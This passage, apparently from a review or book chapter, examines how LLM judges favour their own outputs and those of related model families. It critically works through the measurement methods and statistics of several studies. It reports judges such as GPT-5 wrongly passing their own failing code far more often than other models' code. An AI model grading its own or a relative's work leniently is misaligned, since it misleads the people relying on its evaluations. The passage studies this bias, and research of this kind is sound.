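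## Self-preference: judges that favour their own output

When one model both writes and grades, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in Liu and colleagues' study of feature accounts, it may disagree with another judge because it wrote the text. Agreement statistics don't take authorship into account. A judge shows self-preference when it favours its own output more than the quality warrants, so measuring self-preference requires a separate measure of quality. Researchers have tried four approaches, each of which relies on an assumption that can fail.

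### When a judge is right to prefer itself

Suppose a judge compares 100 of its own answers with another model's and picks its own 70 times. If 70 of its answers are better, the judge may be right. If only 60 are better, it has picked its own answer 10 times too many, but this is a net figure. The judge might have wrongly picked its own answer in 16 of the 40 cases where it wasn't better, and wrongly rejected it in 6 of the 60 cases where it was.

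Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two parts with a formula that amounts to:

bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − m)

Here a is the share of comparisons in which the judge's answer is better, u is how often the judge picks its own answer when it is worse, and m is how often it picks its own answer when it is better. In the example, this gives 0.40 × 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.10.

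Only the first part, the unearned votes, can be self-preference. A judge that picks its own output in 48 of the 60 cases where it should, and in 12 of the 40 where it shouldn't, has a net bias of zero but still casts 12 unearned votes. Those may be ordinary mistakes, since it also votes against itself by mistake 12 times.

### Recognition and predictability

In early research on why judges favour their own text, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether judges recognise it (*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*). Without special training, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own news summaries from those written by people and other models with some accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned models and found that a model's preference for its own summaries increased linearly with its ability to recognise them.

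Their scoring shows why later researchers wanted a measure of quality. In an example from a forum post about the paper, GPT-4 gives its own summary 3.0 and Claude 2's summary 2.0, so Claude's normalised score is 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. A score below 0.5 means GPT-4 preferred its own summary, but GPT-4 would get the same result if its summary were better. Panickssery and colleagues define self-preference as a judge scoring its own text higher than other text that human raters consider equally good, so their measure depends on the human ratings being accurate.

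Koki Wataoka, Tsubasa Takahashi and Ryokan Ri proposed a different explanation in 2024. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, and judges may favour predictable text whoever wrote it. On this account, a judge doesn't need to recognise its own text to favour it, and it should favour another model's text just as much if that text is equally predictable to it.

### Gold judgments from other models

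One way to account for answer quality is to ask outside judges. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the majority vote of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the gold judgment. They measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate those answers get under the gold judgment.

When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, slightly below the gold figure of 54.5%. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, so comparing the two judges without the gold figure would have wrongly suggested mild self-preference by Qwen.

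The method assumes that the gold judges' own biases are small or cancel out. Chen, Wang and colleagues checked this on 100 comparisons between two Llama models. The gold judges gave the larger model a win rate of 66% and human annotators gave it 63%, but the two groups agreed on only 74 of the 100 comparisons (kappa 0.43). The method can tolerate many errors if they fall equally on both sides, but not a bias that all three gold judges share, such as a preference for one model's layout.

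It also mistakes guessing for self-preference. If a small model deserves to win 10% of comparisons and judges by coin toss, it will give itself 50%, an apparent bias of 40 points. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a bias of 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, and Roytburg and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that this was because it was guessing. When its own answer was worse, it gave that answer an average of 49.8% of its vote, and when Roytburg and colleagues substituted another model's worse answer, it gave that one 50.0%. Better judging probably explains part of why Chen, Wang and colleagues found less self-preference in larger models.

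Their result for Claude 3.5 Haiku has another problem. Haiku preferred its own answers in 96.6% of comparisons, against a gold figure of 88.0%. But the 96.6% excludes the more than 45% of comparisons in which Haiku's choice changed with the order of the answers. The remaining comparisons were probably easier, and a better answer would win those more often anyway. Chen, Wang and colleagues say only that Haiku may have a bias.

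### Answers that a program can check

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided gold judges by using mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Each of eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, with each pair shown in both orders. Comparisons are most informative when exactly one answer is correct.

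Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. Most of the strong models' votes for their own answers were correct, including 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answers on these comparisons in mathematics. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the multiple-choice questions.

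These figures are compatible because a strong model's answer is usually the correct one. For example, if its answer is correct in 95 of 100 comparisons, and it picks its own answer in all 95 and in 4 of the other 5, then 96% of its votes for itself are right, but it still votes for itself in 80% of the cases where it shouldn't.

Stronger models tended to have higher rates of wrong self-votes, especially in mathematics and on the multiple-choice questions. They may have been repeating their mistakes rather than favouring their own output. A question that a model got wrong is hard for that model, so when it judges, it may work through the question again, make the same mistake and choose the answer that matches. It would then have chosen the same wrong answer whichever model had written it.

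### Pairs of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of equally good answers, where a judge would have no reason to prefer one on quality. Twenty models answered 100 requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other.

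Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline from pairs written by two other models. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −0.229. Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them and three showed no clear bias.

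The result is useful evidence against the idea that all judges favour their own output, but it assumes that the paired answers really are equal in quality. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Three people sorted 1,000 of the answers into quality groups, using a sample chosen to include many close calls, and their groupings matched the automated method on 79.8% of pairs. That is reasonable for difficult cases, but one model's answers could still be consistently a little better than their scores, and its preference for its own answers would then look like bias.

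The baseline also removes less than Yang and colleagues say it does. They intend it to remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers. But their definition counts each pair of other models' answers once in each direction, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge makes the same choice in both orders, regardless of which answers it prefers. A judge that prefers long answers will therefore get a positive score if it writes long answers, even if authorship doesn't affect its choices, and a negative score if its answers are shorter than those it prefers.

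A score near zero doesn't guarantee fairness either. Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of −0.001, but it chose its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, and it did no better than chance even on pairs with a large difference in quality. Yang and colleagues screen for this and treat seven of the twenty models as too weak to judge.

### Another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues tested whether judges that wrongly vote for their own answers make the same mistake with other models' answers. They began with comparisons that the judge's own answer should have lost. They then replaced that answer with another model's losing answer to the same question, kept the opponent the same, and asked the judge again. Only the extra votes the judge gave its own answer, compared with the replacement, count as self-preference.

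In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave an average of 54.1% of its vote to its own wrong answers and 34.1% to the substitutes, so 20.0 points of apparent self-preference remained. Llama 3.2 3B gave 30.6% to its own wrong answers and 35.7% to the substitutes, so its apparent self-preference disappeared. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, which included repeats of four earlier studies, only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

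Roytburg and colleagues also report that ordinary judging errors account for 89.6% of measured self-preference. This figure matches the unweighted average of the percentage reductions in their results, excluding the news summaries, so it doesn't mean that every judge kept about a tenth of its bias. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge ended up favouring the substitutes, and these offset the smaller reductions for judges that kept a substantial bias. Gemma 2 9B kept over half of its original bias on general requests, and seven of eleven judges still had a significant bias on the multiple-choice questions.

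This approach assumes that a judge without self-preference would be as likely to choose the substitute as its own answer. But the matching guarantees only that both answers lost, and one could have lost by much more. For example, in the news summary test, which repeats Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries 49.2% of its vote on one dataset and the substitutes 67.0%. GPT-4 may have been biased against its own summaries, but the substitutes came from DeepSeek-V3 and two models with 405 billion parameters, and some were probably just better.

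For the checkable tasks, Roytburg and colleagues also matched more strictly, using only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell from 12.8 points to 7.9, which suggests that part of it came from the judge treating the wrong answer as correct. The rest must come from something else in the response, such as its reasoning or style. But Llama 3.3 70B's excess rose from 4.4 points to 13.5, so the choice of substitute can greatly change the result for a single judge.

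Asking judges to reason before they vote does not reliably reduce self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduced wrong self-votes, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects once they applied their control, and Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes increased the bias. Yang and colleagues had more success asking judges to choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four highly biased judges.

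### Twelve judges and yes/no criteria

In all these studies, judges chose between two texts. Judges more often give each feature description its own yes/no verdict, a format that Pombal and colleagues studied in April 2026. Twelve models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families produced answers, and each model judged the answers from all twelve, one criterion at a time.

A program supplied the gold labels for two of the benchmarks, IFEval and LiveCodeBench. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The LiveCodeBench sample has 177 programming problems, with 5,685 tests as the criteria. The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations with criteria that people wrote, and no program can check most of them.

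Their measure starts with an overestimation rate, which is the share of a generator's failed criteria that the judge marked as passed. They divide a judge's rate for its own output by its average rate for unrelated models. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 60 of the 200 criteria that its own output failed, a rate of 30%. For three unrelated models, it wrongly passes 40 of 200, 30 of 300 and 60 of 400. Those rates are 20%, 10% and 15%, which average 15%, so the ratio is 30 / 15 = 2. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of every model's failed criteria, including its own, gets a ratio of 1, so general leniency cancels out.

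On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20.15. On IFEval, eleven had ratios above 1, but only two of those were statistically significant. The table gives the LiveCodeBench rates for five judges. The last column, calculated from the published counts, estimates how many points a judge adds to its own pass rate by grading its own output more leniently than an unrelated model's.

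| Judge | Own failures passed | Others' failures passed | Ratio | Points added to own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 2.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −0.2 |

GPT-5's ratio is large mainly because it was an excellent judge of other models' code. It failed only 337 tests itself and, as a judge, wrongly passed 128 of those failures. Claude Sonnet's ratio is less than a tenth as large, yet self-preference adds almost as much to its score. Self-preference inflates Llama Maverick's score the most in the table, even though its ratio is only 1.34, because Maverick failed so many tests and wrongly passed most of those failures.

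Small counts can also make the ratio imprecise. On IFEval, GPT-5 wrongly passed 7 of its own 32 failures, compared with about 5 expected from its rate for other models. That gives a ratio of 1.47, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 2.53. Gemma 3 4B wrongly passed 95.8% of unrelated models' failures on IFEval, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own.

Even so, GPT-5's result on code is real, because the difference between rates of 38% and 2% is very large and 337 failures are enough to establish it.

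### Are a strong model's mistakes just harder to spot?

GPT-5's failing code may be harder to judge because its errors are subtler than a weaker model's. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by how accurately all twelve judges had labelled them, then recalculated the ratio within each group. If difficulty alone explained the ratios, they would fall to about 1.

| Average accuracy of the twelve judges | GPT-5's ratio | 95% interval |
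|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 13.74 | 9.94–19.29 |
| 60–70% | 14.66 | 8.94–21.48 |
| 70–80% | 7.36 | 1.50–15.55 |
| 80–90% | 0.00 | 0.00–0.00 |

Difficulty seems to explain some of GPT-5's ratio of 20.15, but the ratio remained high on the harder answers, where GPT-5 had most of its failures. In the easiest band shown, GPT-5 didn't wrongly pass any of its own answers. Difficulty could explain more of GPT-oss-120B's overall ratio of 5.97, which dropped to 1.13 in the hardest of these bands, with an interval that includes 1. Its ratio was higher in the other bands.

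A second check used only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5's ratio was 5.45 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 209 shared failures, and 12.33 against Qwen 3 235B, on 247. The intervals are wide (3.07 to 12.80 and 6.45 to 39.00), but both are well above 1. But two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread a problem when writing the code, it might misread it the same way when judging and miss the error.

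Pombal and colleagues also looked for what triggers the bias. Among the nine judges with openly available weights, the combined LiveCodeBench ratio was 1.88 for answers that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its own answers that it failed to identify. This supports Panickssery and colleagues' account, although a judge might also be more likely to claim code that looks correct to it. Predictability explained the bias less well. When they compared only the text that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, but only 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Length also mattered on LiveCodeBench, where the ratio across all twelve judges was 0.90 for their shortest answers and 5.32 for their longest.

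On IFEval, the nine open judges showed much more self-preference when they chose between two answers than when they judged criteria or gave a single score. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a judge can identify its own answer more easily when it sees the two together. Yes/no labels are therefore safer than a choice between two answers for grading descriptions, though single scores worked about as well.

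### A medical benchmark with judges as the truth

For HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges, the largest from each family but with GPT-oss-120B in place of GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio against this vote was 1.54. After adjustment for its general leniency, it gave itself 4.6 points too many on a 100-point scale.

Some judges had ratios below 1. Llama Maverick's was 0.71, compared with 1.34 on LiveCodeBench, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 1.71 to 0.90. A judge's self-preference can therefore vary by task.

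The majority can be wrong. Of the criteria that the majority failed, GPT-5 passed 8.3% for its own answers and 5.4% for other models' answers, so its ratio reflects a difference of 2.9 percentage points. The same majority also rated GPT-5's answers the best. If weaker judges wrongly failed some of GPT-5's better medical answers, GPT-5 would look biased for correctly passing them.

Pombal and colleagues argue that their figures are more likely to be too low, because each judge's family has a vote in the reference. When they removed the GPT vote, GPT-5's ratio rose to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26. This is good evidence that including a judge's family in the reference can hide the judge's bias, but it doesn't show that the remaining judges were right about GPT-5's answers. Each of the five scored above 0.6 on HealthBench's own test of judges, where 1 is perfect. Pombal and colleagues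 consider that solid for this benchmark, but it leaves plenty of room for error. The LiveCodeBench result is much stronger evidence against GPT-5 because a program determined which tests had failed.

Whatever the cause, the choice of judge can greatly change the gap between two models. GPT-5 led Gemma 3 4B by 23.5 points under the majority vote. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points too many and gave GPT-5 12.5 too few, so almost the whole lead would disappear if Gemma 3 4B were the only judge.

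### A committee of five families

Pombal and colleagues also tested a committee of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 3 27B, Llama Maverick and Qwen 3 235B, each with one vote. The table gives the LiveCodeBench ratio for each model's output, first with that model as the only judge and then with the committee.

| Model that wrote the code | Judging alone | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
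| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The reductions for the first four are statistically significant. On IFEval, the committee's effects were smaller and none was significant on its own.

Pombal and colleagues conclude that a committee reduces self-preference without eliminating it. The reduction makes sense, since GPT-5's vote now decides the result only when the other four split evenly. But the remaining 4.18 isn't a clean measure of bias, because the other four judges, all from different model families than GPT-5, may also have found its mistakes hard to spot. Even an unbiased committee would not necessarily score 1 for every model. The 0.48 for Llama's code, for example, probably reflects mistakes that were easy to catch, since the committee is presumably not biased against Llama.

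Pombal and colleagues attribute the committee's success mainly to its members' accuracy and only slightly to their coming from different families. Their regression doesn't establish this, because it predicts the average ratio of the members judging alone, not the committee's ratio, and greater accuracy was associated with higher ratios.

### Descriptions written and graded by one model

None of these studies tested feature descriptions, so they do not directly estimate how much a model favours the ones it wrote. The closest evidence in the interpretability work is van der Ben and colleagues' comparison, in which Gemini Flash did not obviously favour its own descriptions. However, most of the scores in that comparison had an answer key.

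For ratings of coherence or specificity, some of the risk is probably lower than in programming. A description is often a single phrase with few signs of who wrote it, and self-preference on LiveCodeBench was weakest for short answers. Repeated mistakes are a bigger worry. An explainer that mislabels merely formal texts as "legal documents" may make the same mistake when it grades the description, even if the description is short and the author's name is hidden.

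Researchers could measure the bias by adapting Roytburg and colleagues' control. Recorded activity partly shows whether a feature's description is correct, so they could find features for which the judge's own description and another model's get the same low detection score from an unrelated scorer. They would then ask the judge whether each description matches its feature. If the judge passed 400 of its own 1,000 poor descriptions and 340 of the other model's 1,000, the excess would be 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. With only 100 descriptions from each model, the margin would be about 13 points, too wide to detect a bias of that size.

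To find out where the excess came from, they could have a third model reword both sets without changing their meaning. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both sides' chatbot answers in the same style, Llama 3.1 8B's measured bias fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. If the excess for feature descriptions also shrank, the judge was probably responding to its own wording. If it stayed the same, the judge was more likely repeating its own misreading of the feature.

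## Family bias: judges that favour related models

A researcher can avoid self-preference by choosing a judge that didn't write the descriptions, but a larger or newer model from the explainer's family may still favour the explainer's text. Measuring this family bias takes at least two judges and text from at least two families, because with only one judge's scores, a researcher can't tell bias from leniency or from real differences in quality.

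### Comparing two judges on the same text

Suppose Judge A and Judge B label a new set of 1,000 descriptions, 500 written by an explainer from Judge A's family and 500 by one from Judge B's. The table shows the share that each judge passes.

| | Explainer from family A | Explainer from family B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 72% | 60% | 12 points |
| Judge B | 66% | 62% | 4 points |

The two gaps differ by 8 points, a difference statisticians call an interaction between judge and generator. It would still be 8 points if Judge A became more lenient and its pass rate for each explainer rose by 5 points, because its gap would still be 12. It would also be 8 points if explainer A improved and its pass rate from both judges rose by 5 points, because both gaps would grow by 5.

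Some studies instead keep the generator fixed and compare the judges. Explainer A's pass rate is 6 points higher with its related judge than with the other judge, and explainer B's is 2 points higher, for an average lift of 4 points. With two families, the average lift is always half the interaction. An interaction of 8 points in one study and an average lift of 4 points in another can therefore represent the same amount of bias.

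With 500 descriptions per explainer and judges that disagree on 22% of labels, as they do in the running example, the margin of error on the interaction is about 6 points.

Without gold labels, the pass rates can't show which judge is biased, because they fit three possibilities equally well. If explainer A's descriptions really are 4 points better, Judge B's gap is correct and Judge A favours its relative by 8 points. If they are 12 points better, Judge A's gap is correct and Judge B favours its relative by 8. If they are 8 points better, each judge favours its relative by 4.

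A judge can also rate its own family highly without favouring it more than other judges do. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), three judges scored about 450 transcripts of AI behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 was more lenient than GPT-5.2, scoring 0.63 points higher on average, and it gave Claude models 0.34 points more than other models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gave Claude models similar advantages of 0.39 and 0.35 points. This is good evidence against a bias peculiar to the Claude judge, though all three judges could favour Claude's style.

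The same calculation can be applied to published interpretability results. In Khan and colleagues' study of circuit explanations, two of the agents ran on models from the judges' own families, GPT and Gemini. For descriptions of components, the GPT judge gave the GPT agent 0.48 and the Gemini agent 0.60, while the Gemini judge gave them 0.58 and 0.67. The interaction is (0.48 − 0.60) − (0.58 − 0.67) = −0.03, which gives no sign of family bias. On whether the agent had identified the circuit's task, the interaction is (0.73 − 0.85) − (0.67 − 0.90) = 0.11, which is in the direction of family bias. In a benchmark of 84 small models, however, 0.11 corresponds to about nine verdicts, so chance could explain it. Both judges ranked the four agents in the same order on that question.

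An interaction can arise without favouritism if one judge is more skilled. In the earlier example, a judge that wrongly passed a third of bad descriptions shrank the gap between two explainers from 30 percentage points to 20. A perfect judge would measure the full 30, so the interaction between the two judges is 10 points. If the perfect judge came from the better explainer's family, this interaction would look like family bias.

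Differences in skill between judges can look like family bias, and this seems to happen in practice. On one set of chatbot questions in *CyclicJudge* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Qwen 2.5 7B, a small and older model, 1.04 and 1.14 points below the average of all the judges. GPT-5.2 scored Claude 0.71 below the average, and Claude scored GPT-5.2 0.23 below. Strong judges probably notice more of a weak model's faults. A weak Qwen judge that missed those faults would seem to favour Qwen, even if it missed the same faults in every model's answers. So an interaction between judge and model is evidence of family bias only when judges favour models from their own family and differences in skill don't explain it.

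### Four families judging one another

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applied this comparison to four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared the responses from every pair of families, in both orders. This gave 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges).

A response got 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders, so each response got 0.5 if the judge picked different winners in the two orders. A judge's support for a family is the average score of that family's responses. Because each comparison divides one point between two responses, a judge's support for the four families always adds up to 2.00.

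A simple check for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other three families an average of (2.00 − 0.620) / 3 = 0.460, a gap of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a gap of −0.004. By this measure, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks fair.

Comparing judges on the same generator's responses gives a different result. The three other judges gave Qwen's responses an average score of 0.544, and the Qwen judge scored them 0.076 higher. The three other judges gave Yi's responses an average of 0.421, and the Yi judge also scored them 0.076 higher.

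| Family | Support from its own judge | Its judge's support for other families | Support from other judges | Gap within the judge | Lift for the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

The first comparison goes wrong because Qwen's responses were better. The four judges gave them 0.563 on average, 0.084 above the average for the other three families. The gap of 0.160 is this quality difference plus the lift of 0.076. Yi's responses were 0.080 below the average of the others, which cancelled out a lift of the same size.

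The lift averages 6.7 percentage points across the four families, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. The gaps within each judge also average 6.7 points, because the quality differences cancel out across families. This flawed comparison therefore produces the correct overall bias but attributes it to the wrong judges.

Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of 1.09 points between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking that uses an AI judge. Win rates on that ranking aren't the same quantity as support, but a bias of several points could reorder models that close together.

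### How much of the lift could be skill?

The lifts in the table may still partly reflect differences in the judges' skill. A Yi judge that chose at random would give every family 0.5. The other judges gave Yi 0.421, so the random judge would show a lift of 0.079, slightly more than the real judge's. The real Yi judge changed its verdict with the order of the responses on 53.4% of pairs, about as often as a random judge would, so this inconsistency could explain much of its apparent bias.

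The Qwen judge was the most consistent of the four, and Qwen's responses were the strongest, so the judge may have favoured them because it was better at recognising good answers. When Awuni and colleagues removed the Qwen judge, the overall lift fell from 6.7 points to 3.7.

Gemma's lift is harder to attribute to a lack of skill. The other judges rated Gemma's responses below average, at 0.459, while Gemma's own judge rated them above average, at 0.543. A lack of skill should pull a judge's support towards 0.5, but this judge's support went above 0.5.

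Awuni and colleagues tested whether response quality explained the result by adding human labels to a regression. Two researchers labelled 400 pairs without knowing which models had written the responses, and agreed on 266 of them (kappa 0.48). Of these pairs, 248 could be matched with verdicts from all four judges. On those 248, a family tie raised the odds of a favourable verdict by about 45% (a coefficient of 0.370). Adding the human labels raised the coefficient to 0.382.

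The check is reassuring but weak. Every response went to all four judges, which already made family ties almost unrelated to quality, so there was little for the labels to correct. The regression also leaves out differences in how strongly judges respond to quality, and the skill explanation depends on those differences.

Response order influenced these judges more than family did. They picked different winners on 55.4% of pairs when the responses swapped places, and chose the first response 77.8% of the time. Ordinary noise can't produce so many changes, because a judge that picks the better response with probability p each time changes its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Gemma changed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, about the rate expected from a judge that ignored the content and picked the first response 88% of the time.

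Judging each pair in both orders stops position bias from favouring any family, but it also hides family bias, because a verdict that changes with the order becomes a tie. On the pairs where judges gave the same verdict in both orders, the lift was 21.1 points. Those pairs are a selected group, and far more of them came from the Qwen judge than from the Gemma judge, so this figure isn't a corrected estimate.

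These rates also limit how far the result applies to newer judges. Norman and colleagues' judges changed an average of only 9.9% of their MT-Bench verdicts. Awuni and colleagues used older models, mostly compressed. They repeated the test with the smaller model from each family, uncompressed, and got a lift of 6.6 points. They say that no judge graded its own text, but they list only two models per family and used the same responses in both tests, so it isn't clear how both tests could have avoided self-grading.

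### Predictable text as a possible cause

A judge may favour related models because their text is more familiar to it, as Wataoka and colleagues proposed for self-preference. To test this, Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each response. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for text from related models and −1.38 for other text. This difference of 0.69 means that a typical token from a related model was about twice as probable (e^0.69 ≈ 2).

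Adding this measure to the regression reduced the coefficient for a family tie from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. Judges also tended to favour the response they found more predictable, whoever wrote it.

Coefficients in this kind of regression can change when a new variable is added, even if that variable isn't a cause, so the 61% drop doesn't show that predictability causes 61% of family bias. Shared training could also make a related model's text both more predictable and more likely to be favoured, without one causing the other. A Qwen judge might favour Qwen's headings and lists because it was trained to write the same way, and might still favour them if someone made the wording less predictable. Predictable text may also sometimes be better. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that changes how predictable the responses are while keeping their quality the same.

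### Why two studies disagree about Llama

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues reached a different conclusion about Llama a year earlier, in *Play Favorites* (2025). They collected answers from nine GPT, Claude, Llama 3 and Mistral models to 596 prompts. Three people rated each answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness, and the nine models rated the answers too.

Their regression treats a judge's score as the sum of several parts:

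score = judge's baseline + b × human score + s (if the judge wrote the text) + f (if a relative wrote it)

The formula also includes an adjustment for each quality rated. Each judge has its own b, which measures how strongly it responds to quality. In the paper's illustration, b is 0.8 and s, the self-preference term, is 0.25. With a baseline of zero, an answer that people rate 0.5 gets 0.40 if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it. If f, the family-bias term, were 0.10, a related model's answer would get 0.50. Because s and f are separate, self-preference doesn't inflate the estimate of family bias.

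The GPT and Claude judges favoured related models, and the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The biases were small, but most scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, where a difference of 0.02 can change which model ranks first.

Part of the disagreement about Llama may be chance. Llama's lift in the newer study was the smallest of the four, at 3.4 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.0. In the test without compression, the interval reached zero. The studies also used different models (Llama 3 in one, Llama 3.1 in the other) and different formats. Judges in the newer study chose between two responses, which exposes slight preferences that disappear when nearly every answer gets a high score.

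The studies differ in how they account for quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues compare each judge's scores for different generators and use human ratings to adjust for quality. Those ratings were noisy, with an alpha of 0.28, though the alpha was low partly because most labels were the same. If noisy ratings remove only some of the quality difference, strong families will look favoured and a weak family's bias will be hidden, as Yi's was in the first comparison above. The GPT and Claude families included the strongest models, and the two weakest were a Llama and a Mistral.

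There is evidence against this explanation. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with ratings from AI judges outside the family, GPT and Claude still showed family bias. The bias also remained after they removed the two weakest models. Their method also has an advantage over Awuni and colleagues' because it lets each judge respond to quality differently. Running both analyses on the same data would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

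### Does a judge favour relatives as much as itself?

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 620 questions from doctors. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. A judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The two judges in a family ranked the family's answers 1.27 places higher than the six unrelated judges did.

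The two averages together allow separate estimates of family bias and self-preference, although Ansari and colleagues say they can't separate the two because the second figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. Let s be a judge's advantage for its own answer and t its advantage for its sibling's, both measured against unrelated judges. The second figure is the average of s and t, so s + t = 2.54. The first figure compares a judge with seven others, one of which is the sibling, so s − t/7 = 1.22. Solving these gives about 1.4 places for the judge's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's.

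If judges had not favoured their siblings' answers, the family figure would have been only about 0.6, so these judges seem to have favoured a sibling's answer almost as much as their own. The rankings compare judges only with each other, without a finished review by doctors, so they don't show whether the related or the unrelated judges were closer to the truth.

Family bias, again measured against the majority vote and adjusted for leniency, was much less regular in Pombal and colleagues' HealthBench scores. They report that Gemma judges tend to overestimate other Gemma models, but in the individual scores this comes mostly from one small judge, Gemma 3 4B, which overestimated the 12B and 27B models by 8.5 and 5.8 points. The 12B and 27B judges underestimated each other by 2.4 and 0.6 points.

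The two larger Gemma judges scored Gemma 3 4B too high by 3.1 and 4.4 points, but both Llama judges and the two smaller Qwen judges also scored it too high, by between 3.2 and 4.9 points. This comparison therefore shows little sign of family bias in the larger Gemma judges. GPT-5, which favoured itself, scored GPT-oss-120B too low by 1.5 points, so self-preference doesn't always extend to related models.

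The direction of the bias can also change with the task. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared each judge's support for smaller models from its own family with other judges' support for the same models. Support was 3.80 points higher from the Gemma judge and 2.63 points higher from the Llama judge, but 2.78 points lower from the Qwen judge. Awuni and colleagues, by contrast, had found a lift of 7.6 points for Qwen.

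*Feedback Forensics* (2025) comes closer to what labelling pipelines do, using AI models to label personality traits in other models' text. Replacing a Gemini labeller with a Claude one lowered the measured strength of traits in Gemini models by 0.025 and raised it in Claude models by 0.016, both relative to GPT models, which were related to neither labeller. The effect was concentrated in certain traits, so an average over all traits could hide a larger bias in the trait a researcher cares about.

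*AURA-Eval* (2026) used a panel of three judges to label the behaviour of AI agents as safe or unsafe. For four agents that shared a developer with one of the judges, the researchers replaced that judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and relabelled 250 samples. The share labelled safe fell for all four agents, by 0.4 to 2.0 points, but every interval included zero. Family bias would produce falls like these, but so would DeepSeek being slightly stricter with every agent. Replacing a judge for an unrelated agent as well would have distinguished between these explanations.

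### Judges that favour their students

In the studies so far, the judge and generator had the same developer. Preference leakage can occur between models from different developers, because it depends on where the generator's training data came from.

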